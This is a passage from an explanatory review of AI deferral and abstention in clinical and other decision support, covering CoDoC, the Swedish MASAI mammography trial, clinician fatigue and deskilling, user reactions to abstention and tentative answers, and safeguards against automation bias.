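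−log(share for the correct diagnosis) − m × log(share for deferral),

where m is 1 if the person was right on that case and 0 if not. If the leading diagnosis has a 60% chance of being right and the doctor has an 80% chance, the ideal network gives them shares of 0.6/1.8, or 33%, and 0.8/1.8, or 44%, so it defers.

*Predict Responsibly* (2017), an early paper on training models to defer to a person, found that these models were more accurate than models that simply rejected uncertain cases, at every rate of deferral. But a model fitted to one doctor's strengths may do badly when another doctor takes over.

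Any division of the cases also wastes information, because only one party decides each case. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) gives an example in which a machine and an expert each have a different fact about a case, and either fact alone predicts the answer no better than a coin toss. Half the answers are right however the cases are divided, but a predictor that uses both facts does better. Similarly, a radiologist who knows about a patient's cough and a system that has analyzed the X-ray might do better by combining their evidence than by dividing the cases.

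### CoDoC

Hospitals usually cannot retrain the diagnostic software they buy. A team at Google built CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow) as an addition to existing software, and published it in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023), in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, list the three things it needs for each past case:

- the software's confidence score, from 0 (certainly no disease) to 1 (certainly disease)
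- the clinician's reading of the image
- the truth, for example from a biopsy

CoDoC uses a few hundred or more past cases to estimate how accurate the software and the clinicians are at each confidence score. It never receives the image. Suppose that at scores near 0.05 the software was right in 99% of past cases and clinicians in 97%, while at scores near 0.5 the figures were 60% and 75%. CoDoC would accept the software's answer at 0.05 and defer to a clinician at 0.5. It makes this comparison separately for ill and healthy patients, then weights the two according to whether the hospital cares more about sensitivity or specificity. Typically, cases in a middle band of scores go to a clinician.

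A small set of past cases may contain so few cancers that many bands fit it equally well. CoDoC therefore smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, found that this worked better than choosing the band's limits directly when data were scarce, and about equally well when data were plentiful.

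Researchers tested CoDoC on past mammograms from 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had breast cancer confirmed within 39 months. In Britain's screening programme, two people read each mammogram, with a third opinion if needed.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Two readers, with a third if needed | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC, set to favour sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |
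| CoDoC, set to favour specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |

With CoDoC, the number of human readings per woman would have fallen from 2.1 to 0.7, so most of the mammograms would have had no human reader. The team's main result was a 25% reduction in false positives with no loss of sensitivity, though the specificities in the table imply a reduction of about 20%.

CoDoC also adapted to patient differences it had no direct information about. The software had lower specificity than the readers for women over 70, and CoDoC deferred more often for these women. This recovered much of the loss, but the readers alone still did better in that group.

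On a set of American mammograms, using another developer's software, CoDoC matched the radiologists' sensitivity of 96.7% and raised specificity from 84.5% to 90.9%, while cutting the number of readings they had to do by about half. However, the test set had only about 30 cancers, so the sensitivity figure is based on 29 correct answers.

The tuberculosis results were mixed. Dvijotham and colleagues tested whether CoDoC could help decide who should have a laboratory test, using chest X-rays from 23,954 people in Dhaka, half for training and half for testing. With three of five commercial systems, CoDoC raised specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points over the software alone by sending roughly every third or fourth case to a radiologist. With the two most accurate systems, it gave no significant improvement. Even when the researchers let CoDoC train on the test cases and use up to ten separate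 bands of scores, it gained almost nothing with these two. No rule based on their confidence scores could have helped much, because the radiologists were too seldom better than the software at any score.

This may become more common as software improves. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a system tested on 115,973 cases had higher sensitivity than the first reader, the second reader and their joint decision, and its specificity was not meaningfully worse. A person can still improve on such a system's results, but only if the rule for dividing the cases can find those where the person is better.

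All of CoDoC's results came from historical data. Clinicians had read the images in their ordinary work, and the researchers later calculated what would have happened if software had decided some of the cases. The calculation assumes that clinicians would read the deferred images the same way they had read them when they were mixed in with all the others. Dvijotham and Cemgil call the research "purely theoretical".

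### The Swedish mammography trial

The MASAI trial of AI-supported breast screening tested a more cautious division on real patients (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). The software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of mammograms at each score.

| Risk score | Radiologists reading the mammogram | Other instructions |
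|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | One | None |
| 8 and 9 | One | Software marks suspicious areas |
| 10 | Two | Software marks suspicious areas |
| Highest 1% of scores | Two | Recall the woman unless the finding is obviously false |

The radiologists could see the risk score while reading but were told to switch on the marks only at the end. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram without the software.

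A radiologist therefore still read every image in both groups. The software decided how many radiologists would read each image, whereas in the CoDoC simulations software decided many cases alone.

| | With AI support | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
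| Cancers found between screenings | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The number of readings fell by 44%. Cancers that appear between screenings are the main test of safety, because they include those that the radiologists missed. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* that these cancers were 12% less common with AI support, with a 95% interval from 35% less common to 18% more common. The trial therefore doesn't establish that AI support reduced them, but it meets the researchers' standard for safety, which was to rule out an increase of 20% or more.

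The 76 extra cancers found at screening are harder to interpret. Only 11 fewer cancers appeared between screenings, so most of the extra ones would probably have gone unnoticed for at least two years. Radiologists may have found them early enough to help the patients, but some might never have caused harm.

Fewer readings could be enough because the cancers were concentrated in the small group of women the software scored highest. According to The Hospitalist's report on the interim results, there was one cancer per 14 women with a score of 10, compared with about one per 164 in the AI group as a whole. The radiologists still used their own judgment, recalling only 189 of the 490 women with the highest 1% of scores. Of those 189, 136 had cancer.

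The trial tested the whole package, so it cannot separate the effect of assigning readers by risk from that of marking suspicious areas. It also took place in one country, with one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and most of the radiologists were experienced. It did not test what would happen if nobody read the low-risk images. Leaving images with scores of 1 to 7 unread would cut the planned readings from about 1.1 to 0.4 per woman, which would strongly tempt a clinic short of radiologists. But Jessie Gommers told ecancer (2026), in *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, that the study does not support replacing healthcare professionals, since at least one radiologist still has to read each mammogram.

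### Harder cases and tired readers

Deferral removes the easy cases from a doctor's day, and a day of hard ones may be more tiring. In the example of 1,000 cases, dividing the work is more accurate than the doctor alone only if the doctor is right on more than 62% of the 400 declined cases. If a doctor would normally get 65% of them right, a drop of 3 percentage points from fatigue would remove the advantage.

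Changes in performance over a day can be larger than that. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity was 83% in the early morning and 72% in the late morning. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) cites a radiologist who made a serious misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, over three times the usual load.

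Both groups propose rules that allow for changes in a person's accuracy. Zhang and colleagues' system counts the cases it has already sent to the person and handles more of the later ones itself. Mou and colleagues' system tracks whether the person's recent answers were right. Both did better in simulations than rules that assume constant accuracy, but the people were simulated too. In a hospital, counting cases would be easier than tracking accuracy, because a missed cancer may take two years to come to light, far too late for the system to adjust for a radiologist's tiredness that day.

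The simplest reply to the objection is that the doctor also has fewer cases. With 400 instead of 1,000, they could spend two and a half times as long on each. This works only if the hospital doesn't fill the freed time with more deferred cases.

A different mix of cases can also change how readers judge an image. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists reread 758 mammograms, half of which showed cancer. Without AI, their sensitivity was 81%, up from 61% when radiologists had read the same images in ordinary screening, but specificity fell from 98% to 67%. Some of this may come from the artificial setting, in which a false alarm harmed nobody, and it is reasonable to be more suspicious when cancer is more common. Still, a rule like CoDoC's, fitted to decisions from ordinary screening, could wrongly predict how clinicians will perform on the cases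 it sends them. Half is an extreme proportion, however, since even in the Swedish trial's high-risk group, only about 7% of the women had cancer.

### Loss of skill

Doctors may lose the ability to do what the system usually does for them. The main evidence is a Polish study by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. After clinics introduced AI, detection of precancerous growths in colonoscopies done without it fell by 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5, according to HMP Global Learning Network). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding a growth were 31% lower.

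The cause may have been a heavier workload rather than the AI. In comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), the clinical AI researcher Venet Osmani points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI was introduced.

A later Norwegian trial (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*) found no such loss. It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI, and recorded how often they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

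| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced endoscopists improved while they had the AI. Afterwards, their performance was about the same as before, after adjustment for how many colonoscopies each endoscopist did in each phase. For the experienced group, the 95% interval for the change in the odds ran from 24% lower to 12% higher. That rules out a fall as large as the Polish one, although the two studies counted different kinds of growth. The Norwegian evidence is weaker for the inexperienced group, since three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

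In both studies, the endoscopists still examined every patient. Under full deferral, doctors would never see the cases that the system decides, so they could lose more skill than either study can show. They might forget what ordinary cases look like, which they need to know to recognise unusual ones.

A hospital could guard against this by sending doctors a random sample of the cases the system would otherwise decide. In the second row of the first table, giving the doctor 30 of the 600 cases the system answers would reduce the number of right answers by less than one on average, because the doctor is nearly as accurate on them as the system. The hospital would also learn how often the system is wrong on cases that nobody normally checks.

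### Responsibility

In the example, the system gets 48 of its 600 cases wrong. If one of these errors harms a patient, the doctor in charge may have to answer for a decision they never saw. It is reasonable to hold a doctor accountable for misreading an image, but the doctor could not have prevented an error on an image that the rule assigned to the system. The hospital that chose the rule and the manufacturer that vouched for the system's accuracy had more control over these errors and should bear more of the responsibility.

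Having a radiologist read every image, as the Swedish trial did, ensures that a person sees each one, but it also leaves one radiologist responsible for a decision that two used to share. If that radiologist misses a cancer on a mammogram with a low risk score, the software's score is part of the cause, because it removed the second reader who might have caught the cancer.

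## What people do when the system gives no answer

Researchers usually estimate the benefits of abstention by running simulations on past decisions, as they did for CoDoC. These simulations assume that people who learn that the system has declined a case will decide it as they would have without the system.

The assumption could easily be wrong. A doctor who sees that the system has no answer might conclude that the case is difficult and take more care, or might conclude that nothing is wrong with the patient. A few experiments have tested what people do.

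### Animals in photographs

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) used photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. Most such photographs contain no animal because wind or heat set off the camera, but a distant or camouflaged animal is easy to miss. A model sorted the photographs and deferred on the approximately 1% whose scores fell in a range where volunteers had been more accurate than the model.

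The researchers showed 80 deferred photographs to 198 people recruited online and asked whether each contained an animal. They chose the photographs so that the model was right on half of them. Each participant saw 20 photographs with each of four messages. The last two figures in the table are calculated from averages the researchers report.

| What participants saw | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|
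| No message | 58.4% |
| Notice that the model had deferred | 61.9% |
| The model's prediction | about 57% |
| Both the notice and the prediction | about 59% |

Participants did best when they knew that the model had deferred but did not see its prediction. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people took the deferral as a sign that the photograph was difficult and concentrated harder, though they did not measure how long anyone looked.

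The experiment does not show that people given a deferral notice do better than people with no system, because all the participants had read about the model and practised with it. They did not know that it had deferred on every photograph, so they may have assumed that photographs without a notice were easy and looked at them less carefully. This could explain part of the 3.5-point difference.

Compared with seeing no message, seeing only the model's prediction raised people's accuracy by 5.1 percentage points when the model was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when it was wrong. By the earlier formula, showing predictions improves accuracy overall only if the model is right more than 8.7/(5.1 + 8.7), or 63%, of the time. The model was right on only 58% of all the photographs it deferred, so showing its predictions would probably lower accuracy in practice too.

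Wrong predictions did more damage partly because participants tended to make mistakes on the same photographs as the model. Without seeing a prediction, they were right on 66% of the photographs the model got right and 51% of those it got wrong. A right prediction could therefore correct a mistake in 34% of cases, while a wrong prediction could overturn a right answer in 51%.

Bondi and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other tasks or to experts. Two wildlife experts who took the same test also did better with the notice, but the effects of the messages combined slightly differently.

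### Clinicians treating respiratory failure

When a patient may have several conditions at once, a system may give an answer about some and decline on others. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* with 259 American clinicians, almost all in hospital medicine. The cases came from 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure, which has three common causes, each with its own standard treatment: antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure, and steroids for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). A patient could have any combination of the three, or none.

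Each clinician judged three patients alone and then six with a model that scored each possible cause from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score. For the other 134, they replaced some scores with the message "the model defers to you".

Jabbour and colleagues used the patients' known diagnoses to choose which 28 of the model's 135 predictions to withhold, whereas a real system would have to estimate which of its predictions are unreliable. About 90% of the 28 were wrong. The researchers deliberately included a few correct ones because no real system would choose perfectly. Both groups saw the other 107 predictions, 91% of which were right. The experiment therefore shows how clinicians respond to a system that abstains almost exactly when it should.

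The table gives the results for the conditions covered by those 28 predictions.

| | Clinicians alone | Mostly wrong predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions correct | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Diagnoses correct | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Conditions missed in diagnosis | 39% | 44% | 46% |
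| Conditions wrongly diagnosed | 28% | 44% | 21% |

Withholding the predictions was better than showing them, because clinicians gave fewer unneeded treatments and missed about as many needed ones. But they missed significantly more needed treatments than they had without the model. Their overall treatment accuracy also fell from 62% without the model to 55%, though this difference was not statistically significant. Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreatment may do more harm than overtreatment in these patients.

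The pattern was weaker for diagnosis, which the researchers had registered as their main outcome before collecting data. Diagnostic accuracy returned almost to its original level, and the rise in missed conditions from 39% to 46% was not statistically significant. The paper puts treatment first because it is closer to what matters for patients, but the evidence that abstention causes more misses would be stronger if the main outcome had also shown a clear effect.

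Another weakness is that the clinicians always judged their unaided cases first, so tiredness or a change of habits during the survey could have contributed to the later misses. The comparison between showing and withholding predictions does not have this problem, because the researchers assigned clinicians to those groups at random.

In the earlier example of divided cases, the doctor was right on 65% of the declined cases, and combined accuracy was slightly higher than the 80% the doctor achieved alone. If the deferral message lowers that 65% to 60%, combined accuracy falls to 79.2%, and the hospital would do better without the system. A fall as large as the one in treatment accuracy would have this effect, but the 1-point fall in diagnostic accuracy would not.

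The model probably still helped the clinicians overall. On the 107 predictions that everyone saw, treatment accuracy rose from 76% without the model to 83% in the group for whom it sometimes deferred. Weighting the two sets by size gives an overall accuracy of about 73% for clinicians alone, 75% with every prediction shown and 77% with the 28 withheld. If the clinicians had treated the withheld conditions as well as they did alone, the 77% would have been about 79%. A simulation that assumed this would have predicted a gain of about 6 points over clinicians alone, but the gain in the experiment was about 4.

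### Why clinicians might miss more

Clinicians may have taken the deferral message to mean that the patient did not have the condition. To try to prevent this, the researchers did not let clinicians see any deferrals until they had selected a statement that the tool "may or may not believe the patient has the condition" and that they should make their own assessment. Clinicians may still have forgotten this while reading a case.

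These clinicians had no figures showing that the model deferred more often on healthy patients than on ill ones, so they had no good reason to treat a deferral as evidence that a patient did not have the condition.

Jabbour and colleagues also suggest availability bias, the tendency to judge something more likely when it comes to mind more easily. If the screen shows a high score for pneumonia and nothing for heart failure, pneumonia may seem to explain the patient's breathlessness, and the clinician may stop looking for a second cause. This could not happen with the wildlife photographs, because each image raised only one question. That difference might help explain why a deferral notice seemed to help people judging the photographs but cause misses among clinicians.

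Clinicians rated cases as slightly more difficult with deferrals. On a four-point scale, the average rating was 1.17 without the model, 1.20 with every prediction shown and 1.27 with deferrals. This fits Bondi and colleagues' idea that people take a deferral as a sign of difficulty, but these clinicians did not make better decisions as a result.

Experience with decision-support tools may help. The 78 clinicians who had used one in practice were as accurate with deferrals as they were alone (61%), and their rate of missed treatments rose by only 2 points. Among the 181 who had not, accuracy fell from 64% alone to 55% with deferrals, and the rate of missed treatments rose by 13 points. The experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the study was too small to compare subgroups reliably. Still, training clinicians on what a deferral means would be inexpensive to test.

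### Effects on later advice

When a system gives no answer on one case, users may treat its next answer differently. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 455 people who made eight financial decisions, such as choosing a credit card or a retirement investment. Each decision had two good options and two or three poor ones. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's response and could then change their choice. They never learned whether they had been right.

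The AI gave one group advice on every decision but showed the other group "No advice available" on two of the middle four. The researchers then compared how often participants in each group switched to the recommended option in the last two decisions, where both groups received the same kind of advice.

| | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts (115 people) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
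| Everyone else (340 people) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Abstention increased acceptance among people who rated their own financial skills highly. It seemed to reduce acceptance among the others, but that difference could be due to chance. Across all participants, acceptance was about 64% both with and without abstention, so a study that ignored self-rated skill would have found no effect.

Abstention seems to have stopped the self-rated experts from losing interest in the advice. When their first choice was poor, those who always received advice accepted it 57% of the time early on and 41% later. In the abstention group, acceptance rose from 61% to 67%. The experts in that group also reported that the advice took less mental effort (2.1 versus 2.6 on a five-point scale). Wolczynski and colleagues think the lower effort kept them receptive, but in their analysis it accounts for only about 2 percentage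 points of the increase in acceptance.

The instructions could also explain the result. The abstention group read that the AI would advise only when its input was highly valuable, while the other group read that it would advise on everything. The researchers reply that experts in the two groups accepted advice at similar rates before the first abstention. This is some evidence against the explanation, but the numbers were small, and the instructions may have had more effect once participants had seen the AI abstain.

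The promise was also untrue, because the researchers chose the abstentions at random. This let them separate the effect of abstention from the effect of better advice, but it deprived participants of some good advice. In the middle four decisions, 83% of final choices were good in the abstention group, compared with 91% in the other group. All the advice was sound, so the experiment could not test whether the experts would also have accepted more wrong advice.

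An earlier experiment separates willingness to follow advice from accuracy. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) had 1,096 people estimate the risk that criminal defendants would break the terms of their release before trial. Participants first gave their own estimate. Some then always saw an algorithm's estimate, some saw it on randomly chosen cases, and some saw it only when a second model predicted it would improve on theirs.

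| When participants saw the algorithm's estimate | Advice accepted | Accuracy score (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Never | – | 0.719 |
| Always | 30.5% | 0.770 |
| On random cases | 68.3% | 0.755 |
| When the second model predicted a benefit | 73.5% | 0.781 |

People's acceptance of advice more than doubled when the system gave it less often, even when it chose the cases at random. But advice on random cases did not make people more accurate than constant advice, because they missed useful advice on the other cases. Accuracy improved only when the system chose well which cases to advise on. If a hospital introduces abstention and acceptance rises, the rise alone therefore does not show that the change has succeeded.

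### Tentative answers

A system can also give its best guess with a warning. Kompa and colleagues suggested this for medical software, and language models often do it by starting an answer with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but". *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of how people respond to such warnings. The 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source they liked. Most also saw an AI search engine's answers, half of which were wrong.

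Some participants saw only plain answers. For others, half the answers began with a first-person warning ("I'm not sure, but...") or an impersonal one ("It's not clear, but..."). The researchers chose these answers at random, so answers with a warning were no more likely to be wrong than answers without one.

People who saw only plain answers were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.8% in the first-person group and 67.9% in the impersonal group. Only the first-person group's improvement over the plain-answer group was statistically significant. Participants with no AI answers did best, at 74.2%.

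A hospital deciding whether to show tentative answers or no answer needs to know how accurate the tentative ones must be to be worth showing. Kim and colleagues' figures give a rough estimate, using the people who saw no AI answers as the baseline.

| What participants saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI answer | 77.9% | 64.7% | – |
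| Plain answer | 88.5% | 33.0% | 75% |
| Answer with "I'm not sure, but..." | 89.2% | 52.0% | 53% |
| Answer with "It's not clear, but..." | 83.1% | 48.0% | 76% |

With the first-person warning, a right answer adds 11.3 points and a wrong one subtracts 12.7, so showing an answer helps only if it is right more than 53% of the time (12.7/24). An answer without a warning has to be right about 75% of the time to be better than none. These thresholds come from an exploratory analysis of only eight questions and could be off by a lot. They suggest that a good warning makes it safer to show an uncertain answer, but not one that is usually wrong. The withheld predictions in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment were right only about 10% of the time, so hiding them was clearly sensible.

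Small changes in wording can greatly affect how often people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on 4% of answers introduced by "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 88% of those with "I'm sure it's". In Kim and colleagues' study, participants ended up agreeing with 73% of the answers that carried a first-person warning, perhaps because a full explanation with links followed the warning.

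Participants also disagreed about what a warning meant. Of the 186 who saw warnings, 102 thought the AI had been unable to answer properly, for instance because its sources conflicted. A few thought the AI was avoiding legal liability or trying to seem more human. A user who takes a warning for a legal disclaimer has little reason to check the answer. First-person warnings made people less willing to use the system. They rated their willingness 2.9 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.3 for plain answers.

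A tentative answer from the system can stop users from admitting that they don't know. A doctor who receives a case that the system has declined may also need to admit this, and order a test or ask a colleague. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, participants answered questions about obscure details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They declined to answer 35% of the time without AI, but only 1% of the time when an AI's wrong answer appeared automatically. When each right answer earned 10 cents and each wrong one cost 10 cents, the figures were 39% and 7%.

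In another of the experiments, access to the AI raised participants' average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100 but lowered the share of questions they answered correctly from 28% to 10%. The researchers had picked questions that the AI would get wrong, and its answers carried no warning, so the results may exaggerate the effect of an answer labelled as tentative. They are still a reason to hide a poor guess, even from users who are free to ignore it.

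### What an abstention message should say

The system should indicate when it declines to answer. If it shows nothing, users may assume there is no problem, much as the medical students in Lyell and colleagues' experiment overlooked dangerous drugs when no alert appeared.

When the system answers for some conditions but declines on others, the message should name each condition it has not assessed and say that the patient may still have it. "The model defers to you" makes clear that the clinician must decide, but not what the missing score means. For a patient with respiratory failure, a better message might be: "Heart failure: not assessed. The X-ray is too blurred for this program to use. The patient may or may not have heart failure, so please assess this separately." None of these experiments tested a message like this, but it repeats the warning when the clinician needs it.

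The message should also give the reason for the abstention, if the system can identify it reliably. The clinician can then retake a blurred X-ray or order a missing test. If the patient is unlike those in the training data, the clinician should be wary of the scores for the other conditions too. If the message gives no reason, users will come up with their own, as Kim and colleagues' participants did.

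By default, a system that gives no answer should also hide its best guess. A hospital could show the guess if it has established from local records that such guesses are right often enough to help its doctors, and it should then put a plainly worded warning before the guess. The hospital should test this with its own staff rather than rely on a break-even figure from online volunteers.

Users also need a truthful explanation of when the system abstains. Telling them that the answers it does give are "high-value" may make them more likely to accept those answers, whether or not they are good. It would be more useful to tell users the system's selective accuracy, which is its measured accuracy on the cases it answers, for example that 91% of its answers at this hospital have been right.

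Developers should test the message a system shows when it gives no answer, along with the rule that triggers it. The test should include a group that works without the system, vary the order of aided and unaided cases, and report missed conditions separately from false alarms, because average accuracy can stay the same while one rises and the other falls. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, diagnostic accuracy was almost the same when the model deferred as when clinicians worked without it, but with deferrals they missed more conditions and made fewer false diagnoses.

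## Safeguards against over-reliance

A confidence threshold cannot stop a system's confident errors, so some wrong advice will always reach users. Developers have tried to help users reject that advice without withholding it. They can show how confident the system is, offer several answers instead of one, ask users to judge the case before they see the advice, slow users down, explain the answer, or train users to question it.

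Any of these can also make users reject good advice. Let p again be the share of cases on which the advice is right. Let A be the points of accuracy that a safeguard adds when the advice is wrong, and B the points it costs when the advice is right. The safeguard raises overall accuracy only if

(1 − p) × A > p × B.

Suppose a system is right 90% of the time. If a warning lowers users' accuracy by 2 points when the advice is right, it must raise their accuracy by more than 18 points when the advice is wrong to be worthwhile, because right advice is nine times as common. A study that measures only how often people follow wrong advice leaves out the loss on right advice, and a message telling users to ignore the system would score best on that measure.

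### Showing confidence

A confidence signal is meant to help doctors focus their checking on the answers most likely to be wrong. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested one on 72 doctors with training in AI. Each doctor assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious errors that the researchers had planted. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw a coloured confidence signal for each case and ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, as a reminder that it makes mistakes.

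According to Lahore University of Management Sciences' registration of the trial, three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro Thinking and GPT-5.1) each rate their confidence in the recommendation. The signal is red if their average confidence is below ChatGPT's accuracy on the standard tests, orange if it is higher but below 100%, and green only if all three are completely confident.

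Doctors who saw the reminder and signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the same group's earlier trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, errors planted in half the cases lowered scores by 14.0 points. The signals might therefore recover about half of such a loss, though the two trials used different models.

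If the whole gain came from the three cases with errors, it would be about 15 points on those cases, but an average over all six cases cannot show whether it did. The signals may also have encouraged doctors to accept good advice, or slightly worsened their decisions when the advice was good. The trial tested the reminder and the colours together, so it cannot show which of them helped.

The signals may also work less well on real errors. Other models may easily spot an inserted mistake but make the same mistakes that ChatGPT makes by itself, particularly as one of the three checkers was GPT-5.1. Real errors are also rarer. Suppose the signal is red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones (invented figures). A red signal is then correct 89% of the time when half the recommendations are wrong, as in the trial, but 30% of the time when 5% are wrong. Doctors may start to ignore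 a signal that is so often mistaken.

Marking a wrong answer as highly certain could do more harm than showing no certainty level. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 studies of clinicians, only two of which tested displaying the AI's certainty. In one, the display improved diagnosis overall, but clinicians did worse when the AI was highly certain.

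### Several candidate answers

A list of possible answers may keep users from settling on one too early. With conformal prediction, the length of the list also indicates how uncertain the system is. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) reports an experiment in which 450 people did three classification tasks with no list, a list of fixed length, or a conformal set, which was shorter for easy cases and longer for hard ones. The two kinds of list contained the right answer equally often.

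People with conformal sets were more accurate than people with fixed lists on all three tasks, by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations. People with fixed lists were clearly more accurate than people with no list on two of the tasks. People with conformal sets also responded fastest on two tasks, so this safeguard does not necessarily slow people down. However, the conformal sets were shorter on average than the fixed lists, so the experiment does not show how much of the benefit came from shorter lists and how much from knowing how uncertain the system was.

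In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 American radiologists diagnose 20 cases from short descriptions and scans. One group worked alone. The other groups saw either GPT-4's single best answer, a fixed list of its five likeliest diagnoses with a short justification for each, or one answer with step-by-step reasoning. The list raised accuracy by only 2.5 percentage points over working alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

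When radiologists saw a list of five diagnoses with a wrong one at the top, they gave that diagnosis as their own answer in 63% to 80% of cases, depending on whether the accompanying explanation was also wrong. They did so in 25% to 31% of cases when shown only a single wrong diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of other diagnoses.

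GPT-4's first answer was wrong in 7 of the 20 cases when it gave a list and in 5 when it gave a single answer, so the two groups did not see the same wrong advice. If the list's errors were on harder cases, the comparison exaggerates the problem. The measure also counts mistakes that the radiologists would have made without GPT-4's advice.

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that the best way to use a prediction set, or list of possible answers, is not well defined, especially for experts who know things the model does not. If a set contains the right answer 90% of the time, it omits it in one case in ten, so a doctor with strong evidence for a diagnosis outside the set may be right to choose it. But the doctor cannot tell from the set how strong that evidence should be.

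### Judging the case first

Users who commit to an answer before seeing the advice have something to compare it with. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested whether this order improves decisions by randomly assigning 70 American doctors to consult a version of GPT-4 either before or after assessing written cases themselves. In both groups, the system could then compare the two opinions and criticise each diagnosis.

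| | Average score | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors without AI | 75% | – |
| AI first, then doctor | 85% | 631 seconds |
| Doctor first, then AI | 82% | 688 seconds |
| AI alone | 87% | – |

Doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored 3 points higher than those who judged first, but this difference could be due to chance (95% interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most for the patient, they did 8.9 points better. They were also faster, by 92 seconds per case excluding six doctors in the judge-first group who did not follow the instructions.

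This result is evidence against having doctors judge first as a way to raise average accuracy when the system is strong. The AI scored 12 points higher than the doctors, so anything that made them rely on it more would usually help. The trial is less informative about whether judging first protects doctors from wrong advice, because the researchers planted no errors. The order also changed the advice, since the model tended to repeat the doctor's diagnoses when it answered second. A cleaner test would have the system answer without seeing the doctor's diagnoses, and would hide its answer until the doctor had finished.

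Jackson and colleagues' review found only one study that compared showing advice before and after users made their own judgement, and its results also favoured showing the advice first. Having users judge first still leaves a record of their unaided answers. Everett and colleagues used such a record to report that scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases after doctors consulted the AI, and fell in 8%. A hospital could collect similar figures without slowing every decision by asking for a first answer on a sample of cases.

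### Making users think

Cognitive forcing means designing a program so that users have to think before they can accept its advice. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) describes the best-known test, in which people recruited online looked at pictures of meals and had to pick out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and choose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions with explanations and was wrong on a quarter of the questions. The analysis covered 199 people.

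Some participants saw the suggestion immediately. Others had one of three forcing designs, which made them click to see the suggestion, answer first and then revise, or wait 30 seconds while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image. The researchers analysed the three designs as one group and found no significant differences among them.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
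|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

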